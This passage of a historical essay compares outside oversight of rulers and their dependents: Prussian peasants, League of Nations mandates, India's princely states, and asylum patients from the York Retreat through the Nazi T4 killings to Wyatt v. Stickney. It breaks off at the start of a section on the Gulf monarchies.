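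After emancipation, lords no longer had to repair peasants' buildings, help them after a disaster or cover their taxes when they could not pay. Eddie (2013) argues in *Freedom's price* that such mutual obligations had left Prussian subject peasants much better off than their free neighbors. Lords had accepted these duties to attract workers after the Thirty Years' War, when people were scarce. Relly (2020), reviewing the book in *O preço da Liberdade*, notes its paradoxical finding that some peasants who had held their land most securely gained less from emancipation than others did.

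The 1811 edict still protected the state's revenue by requiring that farms remain able to pay their taxes and by putting the state's claims ahead of the landlord's. After nobles pressed for changes, the government excluded many smaller farms in 1816. *The Prussian Declaration of 1816, modifying the Regulation Edict of 1811*, limited the right to ownership to independent farms that were on the tax rolls as peasant land and that peasants had occupied in a set year (1763 in Brandenburg and Pomerania). The excluded farms were roughly those that had no value to the treasury. Landlords could keep demanding labor from them, buy them out or absorb them.

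Earlier historians thought that the reforms had destroyed a large part of the peasantry. Newer estimates make that unlikely for the medium and large farms, which were most of the farms in the villages. Shares of the divided common land partly offset peasants' losses, though peasants often exchanged good land for bad. By 1838, 94 percent of the eligible tenants with weaker rights had completed their settlements. Eddie concludes that peasants bargained hard and that many nobles did worse than their tenants. But Relly points out that Eddie's book gives only a few paragraphs to mass poverty and emigration, where we would expect to find the people who lost out.

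### Soil, war and the peasants' own bargaining

Frederick's ban may not explain the whole difference between the two countries. Mecklenburg had better soil than much of Brandenburg. Siemon quotes a lawyer who wrote in 1811 that Mecklenburg was a splendid stretch of land, yet far more thinly populated than Brandenburg with its sandy soil. Lords gain more from taking over good land, so they might have evicted more peasants in Mecklenburg even under the same laws.

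Grain exports were important in both countries. Hagen (1989) reports in *Seventeenth-Century Crisis in Brandenburg* that between 1560 and 1620 Brandenburg exported as much grain for its size as Poland, a famous exporter. Mecklenburg's great wheat boom began in 1789, after most of the evictions.

The effect of war is harder to judge. The Seven Years' War killed 72,000 people in Pomerania, according to the Virtuelles Museum, while Mecklenburg mostly suffered from armies passing through. Heavy losses made Frederick more eager to resettle farms, but they also left more empty farms for lords to take. After the Thirty Years' War, some Mecklenburg landlords drove away peasants who came back to rebuild.

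Mecklenburg's ducal domain offers a better comparison, since it shared the nobles' markets and much of their history. Farms disappeared there too, but Bilguer says that nobles were far more ruthless, because the duke had to consider the state's interests as well as his income as a landlord. Domain peasants were still poor, and officials could dismiss them for farming badly. Swedish Pomerania, another neighbor outside Frederick's control, also lost nearly all its farmers by 1800, according to *Agriculture 1750 up to 1800* from the same museum. Both cases suggest that who controlled the landlords mattered a great deal, although neither rules out differences in soil as a cause.

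Hagen thinks historians have overstated how much Prussia's rulers and nobles determined what happened to peasants. In the usual account, Brandenburg's nobles agreed in 1653 to taxes for a standing army, and the ruler gave them more authority over their peasants in return. Hagen objects that historians have inferred the effects of this deal from political documents without checking whether lords could make peasants obey. In 1681 the same ruler was still complaining that peasants and servants did as they pleased.

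Hagen later wrote a book on the estate of Stavenow in the Prignitz, the district that had angered Frederick in 1755. Friedrich (2003), reviewing the book, describes how peasants there used the labor shortage to limit what they owed. After the Thirty Years' War, landlords restocked farms and suspended rents to attract settlers. In the 1760s villagers petitioned the king against new demands from their landlord, Major von Kleist. A royal commission upheld his right to some of these services in principle, but the supreme appeal court made him reduce the villagers' burdens and stop beating them. A register of 1790 fixed their rents and services, and most of the estate's farms later survived as the peasants' own property.

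Peasants at Stavenow, a well-documented Prussian estate, did much to protect themselves, though one estate cannot represent all of Prussia. Their bargaining is hard to separate from the crown's help, since they won important concessions in royal courts. Labor was also scarce in Mecklenburg after the Thirty Years' War, but landlords there used the law to tie peasants to the estates and then took their farms. Scarcity gave peasants on both sides of the border something to bargain with, but Prussian peasants could also appeal to a king who wanted them to stay on their farms and had the power to overrule their lords.

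## Colonial rulers under outside review: League mandates and India's princely states

Prussian peasants could sometimes appeal to the king against their lord, but most colonial subjects had nobody outside the empire to appeal to. After the First World War, the League of Nations began to review how several empires governed the territories they had just conquered, though it could do little more than criticize them publicly. In India, the British government supervised hundreds of local princes and could depose them. Comparing the two cases helps to separate what an overseer can achieve by exposing abuses from what it can achieve by punishing them.

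### The sacred trust and how review worked

During the First World War, the Allies occupied Germany's colonies in Africa and the Pacific and the Ottoman Empire's Arab provinces. The historian Susan Pedersen covers what happened next in *The Guardians* (2015). She explained in an interview with Shenk in *Booked* that the powers occupying the German colonies all wanted to annex them, but American opposition and a worldwide revolt against colonial rule made this impossible. They agreed instead to govern the territories as "mandates" under the League's supervision.

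*Article 22 of the Covenant of the League of Nations*, reproduced by the United Nations, made the well-being of peoples "not yet able to stand by themselves" a "sacred trust of civilization", with "advanced nations" as their tutors. Seven powers held 14 territories in three classes, according to the Toynbee Prize Foundation's *Guarding Empire, Mandating Statehood* (2015), another interview with Pedersen. Article 22 treated the Middle Eastern territories as provisionally independent and most of the African ones as needing longer tutelage. It allowed South West Africa and the Pacific islands to be ruled almost as part of the governing country.

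Each power sent the League a yearly report. The Permanent Mandates Commission, whose members were mostly former colonial officials, studied the report and questioned the power's representative in Geneva. The Commission then sent its observations to the League's Council, which could ask the power to act on them. The League of Nations' *Minutes of the Third Session* (1923) lists 33 meetings in three weeks, all but two private.

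Inhabitants could petition in writing, but only through the government they were complaining about, which added its own comments. Even the villagers of New Spain could bypass the official they were accusing. The Commission did not hear petitioners in person or inspect the territories, and it could not impose sanctions.

The Commission put pressure on governments mainly through publicity, and the governments under review knew it. In 1922 a New Zealand delegate objected that the Commission had addressed its report to the public rather than to the Council. The chairman, the Marquis Theodoli, conceded that the Commission's only formal duty was to advise the Council, but thought it would be very regrettable if the public never learned of its findings.

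### The attack on the Bondelswarts

South Africa held the mandate for South West Africa, now Namibia. In 1922 its administrator there, Gysbert Hofmeyr, led about 400 men with machine guns, cannon and airplanes against the Bondelswarts, a poor herding people in the arid south. Gordon (2022), in *High Treason*, puts the dead at more than 115 Bondelswart men, women and children, and two on the government side. The Bondelswarts had long complained about lost land, a tax on dogs and rules on branding cattle. The immediate dispute was over their refusal to let the police arrest Abraham Morris, a famous guerrilla leader against the Germans.

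When a member of the British Parliament asked whether the government would stop the bombing, Winston Churchill, the colonial secretary, answered that South Africa held the mandate (Hansard (1922)). The League's Assembly expressed anxiety for the survivors and welcomed South Africa's promise of an impartial inquiry. The inquiry criticized the administration, although one of its three members dissented. According to a cable from Cape Town in Papers Past, an archive of New Zealand newspapers, the inquiry's view was that officials should have called on the people to surrender before bombing them.

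In 1923 the Mandates Commission questioned Major Herbst, an official who had been deeply involved in the attack and had since been promoted. Herbst dismissed his own country's inquiry as biased and unreliable. When members asked who had fired the first shots, he avoided the question, and they did not press him. Gordon points out that a court had just tried the Bondelswarts' leader, Jacobus Christian, for treason, and that the judgment undercut important parts of the official story. The judgment played no part in the debates in Geneva. The Commission relied on governments for most of its information, so it could easily miss evidence that a government did not bring up.

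The Commission still reached a fairly harsh verdict. It blamed the dog tax, the branding rules and a vagrancy law that let police arrest any African without visible lawful means of support, defined as ten cattle or fifty sheep or goats. It found that Hofmeyr had exaggerated the danger, that his troops had acted with excessive severity, and that by commanding them himself he had made it impossible to judge their conduct impartially.

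Herbst saw a draft and asked for another hearing, where he pleaded that strong criticism would weaken the administrator's standing. South Africa's delegate then told the League that the whole white population would resent the report. The Council endorsed the Commission's conclusion about the ultimate cause, but its resolution put much of the blame on earlier German rule and the war, and deplored a lack of understanding "on both sides".

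The survivors seem to have gained very little. Herbst told the Commission that they hardly needed aid and that the men should look for work. In 1925 a friend of Jan Smuts, the South African prime minister at the time of the attack, visited the district and found it "hard to understand how any human beings are able to exist" there.

### What publicity changed

The Bondelswarts affair was fairly typical. Pedersen told the Toynbee Prize Foundation that mandates were not, as a rule, governed better than colonies. In *A World Made Safe for Empire*, a review of Pedersen's book, Greenberg concludes more bleakly that colonial officials largely went on plundering, raping and burning villages as they saw fit. The exceptions were mostly small. Belgium, whose use of forced labor in Rwanda had helped cause a famine, finally provided some food relief after criticism from Geneva. Governments sometimes adjusted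 a policy to protect their reputation among other European powers, especially if they gave up little by doing so.

Pedersen sees the larger effect in international politics. The powers had expected publicity to show how well they governed. But when people in South West Africa, Syria and Western Samoa rose against their new rulers, the League had to investigate, and their grievances became known around the world. According to another review, Times Higher Education's *The Guardians*, petitions rarely won redress but helped mobilize opponents of empire. Some governments learned that they could defeat a revolt and still lose so much standing abroad that staying on was not worth it. This helped colonial subjects as a whole gain independence, mostly decades later, but did much less for the people who had petitioned.

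Publicity also depends on what the reviewers consider an abuse. In Western Samoa, which New Zealand governed, 90 percent of Samoan men signed petitions for self-government. The Commission sided with New Zealand and condemned Olaf Nelson, a part-Samoan trader who helped lead the movement. New Zealand's administrator banished him. Pedersen says the Commission's members sincerely thought that Samoans needed "protection and not rights". The Commission was independent of New Zealand but shared its view of Samoans.

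A ruler can also escape review by giving up formal responsibility. By 1929 Britain was tired of the League's oversight of Iraq and of the cost of occupying the country. In 1932 it gave Iraq independence but kept its air bases and much of its control over oil. The Commission had resisted, partly because it doubted that Iraqis could govern themselves. To win approval, Britain let other powers have a share of the oil and accepted legal protections for minorities such as the Assyrians and Kurds. Greenberg notes that nobody enforced these protections.

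### South West Africa after the League

When the League dissolved in 1946, the new United Nations expected the remaining mandates to become trust territories under its supervision. South Africa refused to convert its mandate, South West Africa, and asked to annex it instead. In 1950 the International Court of Justice advised that South Africa was still bound by the mandate and could not change the territory's status alone, and that the UN could take over the League's supervision. But the Court also found that South Africa had no legal duty to accept trusteeship.

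An advisory opinion doesn't bind anyone, so in 1960 Ethiopia and Liberia, both former League members, sued for a binding judgment. They argued that South Africa had broken the sacred trust by imposing apartheid, its system of racial segregation and white rule. In 1966 the judges split seven to seven, and the Court's president cast the deciding vote. The Court ruled that the two countries had no legal right of their own at stake, so it did not decide whether South Africa was mistreating the territory's inhabitants. The inhabitants could not have brought the case themselves, because only states can sue in the World Court.

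Later that year the UN General Assembly voted to end the mandate, but South Africa ignored the vote, as Quimbee's *Advisory Opinion on Namibia* recounts. In *Legal Consequences for States of the Continued Presence of South Africa* (1971), the International Court of Justice advised by 13 votes to 2 that South Africa was in Namibia illegally and had to leave, but the country stayed for another 19 years.

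Namibia became independent in March 1990, after a long guerrilla war and a 1988 agreement that linked South Africa's withdrawal to the departure of Cuban troops from Angola. The rulings probably mattered, since they made it hard for any government to accept South Africa's claim to the territory. But for most of that time there was no one to enforce them, and South African rule ended 68 years after the attack on the Bondelswarts.

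### Visiting missions and the Nauru phosphate claim

The UN's Trusteeship Council had better means of overseeing governments than the Mandates Commission. It sent missions to the territories, accepted petitions directly and let petitioners speak. Julius Nyerere, who later led Tanganyika to independence, addressed it in New York in 1955. Half of its members administered no trust territory, so the governments under review could not easily outvote their critics. But the Council could not force a government to follow its advice.

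Nauru, a small Pacific island, shows what this meant for people who owned something valuable. Australia administered the island for itself, Britain and New Zealand, and all three wanted its phosphate for fertilizer. Most of the miners came from elsewhere, so the rulers had little need of the Nauruans, who mattered to the industry mainly because they lived on the land it was digging up. In the 1960s Australia proposed moving them all to an island off Queensland, but they refused. UN missions could see the mined-out land, but the mining continued, and nobody had restored the land when Nauru became independent in 1968.

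Independence gave Nauru the right to sue, and in 1989 it took Australia to the International Court of Justice over phosphate land mined out before independence in 1968. Australia argued, among other things, that Nauruan leaders had given up the claim before independence. The Court let the main claim go ahead in *Certain Phosphate Lands in Nauru* (1992). Australia then agreed to pay A$107 million in a settlement (*Agreement between Australia and the Republic of Nauru*, 1993, PacLII). The two sides dropped the case (International Court of Justice, order of 1993), so the Court never ruled on whether Australia had breached its duties as trustee.

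Nauru did better in four years of litigation than in two decades of trusteeship review, probably because Australia had accepted the Court's jurisdiction in advance and faced a real chance of a binding judgment against it. But the compensation reached Nauruans 25 years after Australian rule had ended, for a failure of protection that oversight had not prevented.

### Princes who could lose their thrones

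In 1911 Indian princes ruled about 23 percent of India's people. They ran internal affairs, while Britain controlled defense and foreign policy. After the Indian mutiny of 1857, Britain stopped annexing princely states but kept, and often used, the right to intervene against serious abuses. In 21 of the 71 states studied in *Direct versus Indirect Colonial Rule in India* (Iyer 2010), the British deposed a ruler between 1858 and 1947, usually replacing him with a relative.

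Iyer asked whether people fared better under the princes or under direct British rule. The British had picked areas with more rain and less barren ground, so a simple comparison would mislead. Iyer therefore used a policy of Lord Dalhousie, the governor-general from 1848 to 1856, who refused to recognize adopted heirs and tried to annex any state whose ruler died without a natural one. Whether a ruler died without a natural heir in those years was mostly luck, and it should have affected village schools a century later only by bringing the area under British rule.

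Eight rulers died this way, and the British kept four of their states. They annexed only three of the other 65 states, for other reasons. Iyer compared the districts that had belonged to the eight states with the rest, using data from 1981 and 1991. After allowing for geography, the share of villages with a middle school was 6.1 percentage points lower in the heirless states. Districts in those states were also about 67 points more likely to have come under British rule. If annexation caused the whole gap, its effect was

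6.1 / 0.67 ≈ 9.1 percentage points

In an average district only 25 percent of villages had a middle school, so this is a large effect. Direct rule also reduced the share of villages with a small health clinic by 5 points, compared with an average of 7.5 percent, and the share with a good road by 20 points, compared with an average of 43 percent. There was no longer a clear gap in primary schools. The differences seem to have begun under colonial rule, since literacy in 1911 was about 3 points lower in the British areas, when only 5 percent of Indians could read and write.

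As a check, Iyer looked at rulers who died without natural heirs between 1858 and 1884, when Britain accepted adopted heirs instead of annexing their states. Their districts were not significantly worse off on a combined measure of schools, clinics, canals and roads, which suggests that annexation, not the lack of an heir, did the damage. Higher taxes did not explain the gap either, although princes collected more per person.

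Iyer argues that princes governed better partly because they feared being deposed. A British district officer who did badly usually moved to another district. Landlords who collected revenue for British India could lose their position only by failing to pay the government what they owed, and their areas did worse than other British areas. Princely states whose rulers had been deposed did no better than British districts, so the princes' advantage came from states where no ruler had been deposed, as we would expect if the threat worked.

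### Objections to Iyer's reading

This last piece of evidence is limited because every prince lived under the threat of deposition, so Iyer cannot compare them with princes who did not. States with deposed rulers may have done badly simply because they had bad rulers. Pillai, in *Co-opting the princely states*, also warns that British stories of princely excess, many of them exaggerated or invented, served to discredit Indian authority, so a charge of misrule may reflect British politics as much as how a prince governed.

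Long reigns could explain the results equally well. Each state had only four or five kings between 1858 and 1947, whereas two thirds of British district officers in 1936 had held their posts for less than a year. Olson's theory predicts that a ruler who expects to stay will invest more, whether or not anyone oversees him. Iyer acknowledges that the effects of long tenure are hard to separate from those of the threat.

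Some of the best princely governments also began reforms early. Travancore, in the far south, announced free primary education in 1817, decades before Britain settled on deposing princes without annexing their states. Baroda fits Iyer's argument better. The British deposed its ruler in 1875, and in 1892 his successor introduced compulsory primary education, probably the first in India.

The small sample is a more basic problem. A reader of the economist Chris Blattman's blog objected that the effect of British rule must come from just four annexed states and might be chance. Iyer had already tested for this by repeatedly assigning the "heirless" label to states at random. These random assignments produced a gap as large as the real one about one time in 20 on the combined measure, and about one time in seven for middle schools alone. The overall result is therefore suggestive, but the individual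 estimates are shaky.

Iyer and Weir (2024), in *The Colonial Legacy in India*, found that the gaps in middle schools, clinics and roads had closed by 2001, and they credit government programs that aimed to equalize access. This shows that later governments could undo the harm, but it doesn't undermine the earlier finding. Of the other studies they review, one found faster growth in formerly princely areas, while others found more private investment and less caste inequality in formerly British ones.

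### Why an overseer would act

Iyer's figures imply that roughly 320 princes ruled the 71 states between 1858 and 1947, four or five in each. At least 21 of them, or about one in 15, lost their thrones, and the risk was presumably higher for a prince who governed badly. The League, by contrast, never revoked a mandate, so a colonial power risked only embarrassment. It also matters whether asylum inspectors and outside auditors of AI companies can remove those in charge or only report on them.

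The power to remove a ruler is dangerous if the overseer gains from using it. In 1848 Dalhousie wrote privately that Oudh, a rich northern kingdom, was "on the highroad to be taken under our management". The British annexed it in 1856 on the grounds of misrule. After they gave up annexation, their charges of misrule became somewhat more believable, because they could still install a more obedient prince but could no longer take the state.

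The British mostly wanted order from the princes. The policy set out in 1860 aimed at abuses that might threaten part of the country with "anarchy or disturbance", so a prince whose subjects suffered quietly had less reason to fear intervention. Britain also did not apply the same standard to itself. If Iyer is right, the princes it supervised provided more schools and clinics than its own officials did.

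Germany, which joined the League in 1926, was the most demanding reviewer in Geneva for several years. Since it could not get its colonies back, it wanted to stop anyone else from profiting from them. It insisted that the governing powers were not sovereign in the mandates, had to keep them open to trade with all League members and should make them independent as soon as possible. German officials admitted privately that they would have argued differently if they still had colonies. Germany left the League in the 1930s. After that, only the Council reviewed the Commission's work, which had attracted press coverage and debate when it went to the full Assembly.

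## Patients in asylums and state hospitals

Most of the dependents in the earlier cases gave their rulers taxes, labor or soldiers. Long-stay patients in public asylums usually cost more than they yielded, yet governments kept hundreds of thousands of them. In the United States, state and county mental hospitals held about 559,000 people in 1955. Patients could seldom leave or take their keepers to court. Some were treated kindly, others went hungry, and in Germany doctors murdered patients. Their history is therefore a good test of what protects people whom a ruler does not need.

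### The York Retreat and the promise of cure

In 1790 Hannah Mills, a Quaker widow, died in the York Asylum in northern England. The staff had turned away Quakers who wanted to visit her. William Tuke, a tea merchant, persuaded his fellow Quakers to pay for an asylum of their own. The York Retreat opened in 1796 with room for about 30 patients.

The Retreat's method became known as moral treatment, where "moral" meant something like "psychological". The staff assumed that most patients could control themselves if they had a reason to. They used no chains, gave patients work in the house and garden, invited them to tea in their best clothes, and allowed more freedom to those who behaved well. They still strapped down or isolated a few patients they thought dangerous. The philosopher Michel Foucault later argued that the Retreat had replaced chains with guilt and constant watching. He may be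 right about the patients' freedom, but they were also warm, fed and safe from beatings, which was unusual at the time.

These patients had protections besides Quaker belief. Their families or Quaker meetings often paid for them, and the managers came from the same small religious community. The York Asylum was a charity too, but outsiders saw little of what happened inside. In 1814 a magistrate, Godfrey Higgins, made the staff unlock some hidden cells and found women living there in filth.

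American Quakers opened a similar asylum near Philadelphia in 1817, and state governments followed. Massachusetts opened a hospital for 120 patients at Worcester in 1833. Superintendents there and elsewhere reported curing 80 or 90 percent of recent cases, which gave legislators a selfish reason to pay for good care. In an invented example, supporting an insane pauper costs the public $1,000 over 20 years, and treatment costs $200. Treatment with an 80 percent chance of success saves $800 on average, but at a 15 percent chance it saves only $150, which is less than it costs.

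The number of reported cures was inflated. In the 1870s Pliny Earle, who ran another Massachusetts hospital, showed that superintendents had counted recoveries rather than people, so a patient who relapsed and recovered five times appeared as five cures. Moral treatment may still have helped many patients, but its supporters had justified the expense by promising cures. Once legislators stopped believing those promises, the financial argument for good care became much weaker.

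### How the asylums filled up

A hospital can fill with incurable patients even if most of the people it admits get better. Suppose it admits 100 people a year, of whom 60 recover or die within a few months and 40 stay for an average of ten years. It will eventually have about 400 long-stay patients, and a visitor to the wards will see hardly anyone recovering.

In 1851 the American superintendents' association said that no hospital should hold more than 250 patients, but in 1866 it raised the limit to 600. Alabama's state hospital opened in 1861 with room for about 250, and its first superintendent, Peter Bryce, ran it on the principles of moral treatment. By 1970 the hospital, renamed after him, held about 5,000. In England, the average county asylum grew from about 300 patients in 1850 to more than 1,000 in 1910.

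The way governments divided the bill encouraged this growth. From 1874 the British Treasury paid local authorities four shillings a week for each pauper they kept in an asylum, but nothing for those in workhouses. New York State took over the cost of the insane poor from its counties in 1890, which gave county officials a good reason to reclassify confused old people in their poorhouses as insane. Legislators who had to pay for the patients kept budgets low. Hospitals saved more money by having patients work without pay in the laundry, the kitchen and the fields, so a superintendent could lose a good worker by discharging a patient who had improved.

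Historians disagree about how much the founders' good intentions were to blame. Andrew Scull argues that asylums gave families and local officials a convenient place to put troublesome people, so the asylums were always likely to fill up. Gerald Grob puts more weight on the growing number of old and chronically ill patients, who overwhelmed officials trying to do their best. On either account, doctors kept saying they had a duty to these patients long after they could no longer give them much attention.

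England also had inspectors, the Commissioners in Lunacy. Parliament created them in 1845 and required counties to provide asylums the same year. Some of the commissioners were doctors and lawyers working full time. They visited patients in person, whereas the League's Mandates Commission never visited the people under its oversight, and they published yearly reports. They could help to close a private madhouse by opposing its license, but county asylums answered to local magistrates, who set the budgets.

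The commissioners were most successful against abuses that visitors could see and that cost little to stop. They pressed asylums to record and justify every use of straps or straitjackets, and their use became much rarer. Some of the credit belongs to doctors such as John Conolly, who had given up mechanical restraint at the large Hanwell asylum near London in 1839, before the commissioners existed. The commissioners could not stop the crowding. Many of them preferred small asylums, but they accepted repeated extensions to existing ones because the alternative for many patients was the workhouse.

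### The T4 killings

Budget cuts began to harm patients in German asylums under the Weimar Republic. According to Consider the Source NY's *Nazi Euthanasia Program*, the Nazis deepened these cuts, which fell hardest on patients whom the staff thought incurable or unfit to work. Hohendorf (2016), in *The Extermination of Mentally Ill and Handicapped People Under National Socialist Rule*, describes how the idea of killing such patients had become respectable. In 1920 the lawyer Karl Binding and the psychiatrist Alfred Hoche published a book in favor of ending "life unworthy of life". Hoche added up what the care of these people cost the nation and called them "ballast existences".

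In the early 1920s the head of a Saxon home for mentally disabled children asked their parents whether they would agree to a painless shortening of the child's life if experts found the child incurable. Of those who answered, 119 agreed and 43 refused. The result suggests that family feeling was a weaker safeguard than we might hope, though answering a hypothetical question is very different from handing over a child.

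In October 1939 Hitler signed a note that let selected doctors grant a "mercy death" to incurable patients, and backdated it to September 1, the first day of the war. Historians call this program T4, after its office at Tiergartenstrasse 4 in Berlin. Pearce notes in *Remembering the ‘Unwanted’ Victims* that the regime never put the program into law. Bremer (2025) suggests in *Kinder und Jugendliche der Landesheil- und Pflegeanstalt Uchtspringe als Opfer* that the lack of a law helped the regime keep the program secret and avoid a fight with the churches.

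The office sent asylums a form to fill in for each patient. The form covered race, diagnosis and criminal record, and German History in Documents and Images' *T4 Registration Form (1939/1940)* notes that it also required a detailed description of the patient's work. Three medical experts each received a copy and marked it with a red plus for death or a blue minus for life, usually without seeing the patient. If they disagreed, a senior doctor decided. The program registered more than 200,000 patients and gassed about 70,000 of them in six killing centers, according to *The registration form procedure*, a page from the Berlin memorial to the victims.

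By August 1941 the office had counted 70,273 dead. In regions the program reached early, such as Baden and Austria, it killed half or more of all asylum patients. Staff sent relatives false death certificates and kept collecting fees for the patients' care for about two weeks after killing them, which brought in several million Reichsmarks. For political reasons, the organizers at first spared foreigners, the elderly, and disabled war veterans.

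### What the patients' files show

For decades historians thought the files on the victims of the Nazi "euthanasia" programme Aktion T4 were lost, until about 30,000 of them turned up around 1990 in the archive of the East German secret police. Hohendorf, Rotzoll, Richter and colleagues (2002), in *Die Opfer der nationalsozialistischen „Euthanasie-Aktion T4“*, examined 185 of them in a pilot study. Half of the victims in this sample had been in institutions for about ten years or more. Around a third needed nursing and did no work, nearly half did what the staff called mechanical work, and 5 percent did work counted as productive.

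These numbers cannot show why the experts chose these patients, since the numbers for survivors might have been similar. The researchers therefore compared a much larger sample of victims with patients who had survived, and the biggest difference was in their work. Patients who worked productively and independently had the best chance of living, according to *Exclusion of adults*, another page from the Berlin memorial. Those who could only do simple tasks, such as plucking horsehair or gluing bags, were in great danger, as were patients who were bedridden or whom the staff found disruptive. Most of the victims were women, mainly because staff rated their capacity for work lower than men's. Whether an illness was hereditary made no practical difference, although the Nazis had forcibly sterilized at least 350,000 people on hereditary grounds.

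The contrast between victims and survivors was especially sharp at Uchtspringe, an asylum in central Germany that sent about 1,800 patients to the gas chambers. Holocaust Centre North's *The Ability to Work* cites figures that Maike Rotzoll and colleagues published in 2006. Staff had classed 70 percent of the victims as unable to learn, but only 5 percent of the survivors. Among the victims, 54 percent did no work, and half of these were children. Every adult survivor worked. Bremer reports that the study used only 73 victims' files and 52 survivors' files, but the gap is too large for chance to explain.

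Bremer then compared 232 of Uchtspringe's younger patients whom the program killed with 110 who survived it. For patients aged 11 to 21, survival depended most on how well they worked. For children of ten or under, it depended most on whether the staff thought they could be educated, so the experts were judging how useful these children might become. Bremer also reports that early in the program, many asylum staff did not know what the forms were for and understated good workers' abilities in the hope of keeping them at the asylum. This often condemned those patients to death.

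Some patients survived because the regime found their work useful enough. The patients who glued bags did not produce enough to satisfy it. Work could not save Jewish patients, because the organizers killed them for their descent.

The cost of care does not explain the T4 program by itself. Britain and the United States also had huge numbers of patients who did little work, and wartime shortages made their hospitals worse, but neither government set out to kill its patients. In Germany, the regime and many doctors had come to believe that the nation would be stronger without such people. Some of the psychiatrists who ran T4 wanted every treatable patient to receive new therapies and planned to kill those who did not respond. Like the founders of the American asylums, they valued care mainly for its power to cure, so they saw no reason to look after the incurable.

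### What protest stopped

The killings soon became known. In July 1940 Theophil Wurm, the Protestant bishop of Württemberg, protested in a letter to the interior minister, but the gassings continued for another 13 months. On August 3, 1941, Clemens August von Galen, the Catholic bishop of Münster, denounced them in a sermon that people copied and passed around the country. He warned that if the state could kill people for being unproductive, it could also kill the elderly and soldiers who came home disabled. On August 24 Hitler ordered an end to the gassing of asylum patients.

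Hohendorf thinks Hitler wanted to avoid further damage to public morale. *Disabled people were Holocaust victims, excluded from German society* (2023) says instead that the program had reached its quota of 70,000 victims. The evidence favors Hohendorf's explanation. The invasion of the Soviet Union was going more slowly than planned and Allied planes were bombing German cities, so the regime had reason to worry about public opinion. The T4 office also kept collecting registration forms, which would be odd if it had finished its work.

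The halt applied only to the central program. Doctors kept killing disabled children and raised the age limit to 16. T4's doctors selected concentration camp prisoners who were sick or unable to work, and the program gassed about 20,000 of them between 1941 and 1943. Asylum directors killed adult patients with overdoses and starvation diets until the end of the war. Of the 110 young people at Uchtspringe who had survived T4, 27 died there before the war ended. Bremer concludes that staff deliberately killed patients in that period.

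Pearce puts the total at about 200,000 dead in Germany and Austria and at least 100,000 elsewhere in occupied Europe. The gassings that Hitler stopped therefore account for only about a third of the deaths in Germany and Austria. Von Galen's sermon probably saved lives, because starvation and overdoses were slower than gassing and depended more on each asylum's director. But the same doctors still controlled the patients' food and medicine, and no court or inspector was willing to stop them.

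### *Wyatt v. Stickney*

Patients at Bryce Hospital in Alabama eventually found a court that would act. In 1970 the state's mental health department lost some of its cigarette-tax revenue, and Bryce laid off 99 employees. Some of them joined patients' guardians in suing the department's commissioner, Stonewall Stickney. The first plaintiff, Ricky Wyatt, was a teenager whose aunt worked at the hospital. He was there because of bad behavior, not mental illness.

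The case soon shifted from the layoffs to the patients' right to treatment. In March 1971 federal judge Frank Johnson ruled that the Constitution gave this right to patients whom the state had committed against their will. He reasoned that a state that locks people up to treat them, and then fails to treat them, has no justification for taking away their liberty.

In April 1972 Johnson set minimum standards. Every patient had to have an individual treatment plan. No more than six patients could share a bedroom, and there had to be a toilet for every eight. Patients who did the hospital's work had to be volunteers and receive the minimum wage. For every 250 patients, Bryce needed at least two psychiatrists, four other doctors and 12 registered nurses. After the layoffs, it had 21 registered nurses for about 5,000 patients, compared with the 240 required by Johnson's ratio.

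Alabama could also meet the ratio by having fewer patients, since 21 nurses were enough for about 440. Bryce shrank to a few hundred patients over the following decades. Many people who left or were no longer admitted lived better outside. Others went to nursing homes that were little better than the hospital, or ended up in jail or on the street, as happened across the country when state hospitals emptied. Scotland's poor law had given Highland landlords a similar reason to reduce the number of people they were responsible for.

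The state took decades to comply. Governor George Wallace's administration appealed and lost in 1974. In 1979 Johnson found that Alabama was still far from meeting the standards, and he transferred control of the system from the mental health board to Wallace's successor, Fob James, as the court's receiver. The two sides settled in 1986, but in 1997 another judge, Myron Thompson, found that the state was still breaking parts of the agreement. Thompson closed the case in December 2003, 33 years after it began, and by then many of the original patients had died.

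The patients who remained had far more staff, more space and some privacy, and the hospital could no longer depend on their unpaid work. Lawyers elsewhere used the standards as a model. But in *Youngberg v. Romeo* (1982), the US Supreme Court recognized a narrower right for people in state institutions, to reasonable safety, freedom from unnecessary restraint and the training needed for both. Judges also had to presume that a qualified professional's decision was correct. The ruling made it harder for other judges to write rules as detailed as Johnson's.

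### Federal enforcement since 1980

Patients in a locked ward can seldom find a lawyer, so they may need someone else to sue for them. In the 1970s federal appeals courts ruled that the US Justice Department could not bring such cases on its own without permission from Congress. Congress gave that permission in the Civil Rights of Institutionalized Persons Act of 1980, which lets the attorney general sue a state over a pattern of flagrant conditions that cause serious harm in its hospitals, prisons or nursing homes. The department must first tell the state what problems it found and how to fix them, then wait at least 49 days. Many states have settled rather than go to trial.

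The act created no new rights for patients and gave them no way to make the attorney general enforce it. Enforcement therefore depends on who is in office. The department's Civil Rights Division, which brings these cases, lost much of its staff in 2025. According to press reports that May, about 250 of its lawyers, or roughly 70 percent, had left or were about to leave.

In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order on homelessness that favored putting more people with mental illness in institutions. It told the attorney general to seek to end court rulings and settlements that stood in the way. The order did not repeal the 1980 act, and patients can still bring their own lawsuits. But by then the government had fewer lawyers to check how institutions treated patients.

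### Families, doctors, judges and voters

Families and friends began the two reforms that helped patients most, at York and in Alabama. The T4 office worked hard to deceive relatives, evidently because it feared them. But families had also put many patients in asylums, and some stopped visiting. Doctors who believed in their patients provided the best care of the nineteenth century, but about 40 doctors later served as the experts who marked the T4 forms.

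Judges did more for Alabama's patients than elected officials had. Johnson had life tenure and did not have to worry about the cost to taxpayers, while legislators had underfunded Bryce for generations without losing votes over it. But courts have also failed people in institutions. In *Buck v. Bell* (1927), the Supreme Court let Virginia sterilize a woman in a state institution against her will, and American states sterilized more than 60,000 people under such laws.

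Voters in democracies put up with crowded and miserable hospitals, but they could read about them in newspapers, and no elected government tried to kill patients as T4 did. This is weak evidence that voting itself protected patients, because the democracies also had independent courts, a free press and churches that could speak openly. Self-interest may also protect people who cannot work. As von Galen's sermon suggests, anyone can grow old, go mad or have a disabled child, so even selfish people may want the state to look after those who do. Rulers in the other cases had less reason to think this way, because a Highland landlord was unlikely to become a crofter and a Christian king did not expect to become a Jew.

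## Citizens and migrant workers in the Gulf oil monarchies

Alabama improved its mental hospitals only after judges had pressed it for decades. Kuwait, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) spend far more on their citizens, and no court makes them do it. These citizens cannot remove their ruling families, and the state hardly needs their work or their taxes. Migrants do most of the work in these countries, but the governments treat them much worse than citizens, which is the opposite of what we would expect if usefulness secured good treatment.

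### Oil income and the Gulf bargain

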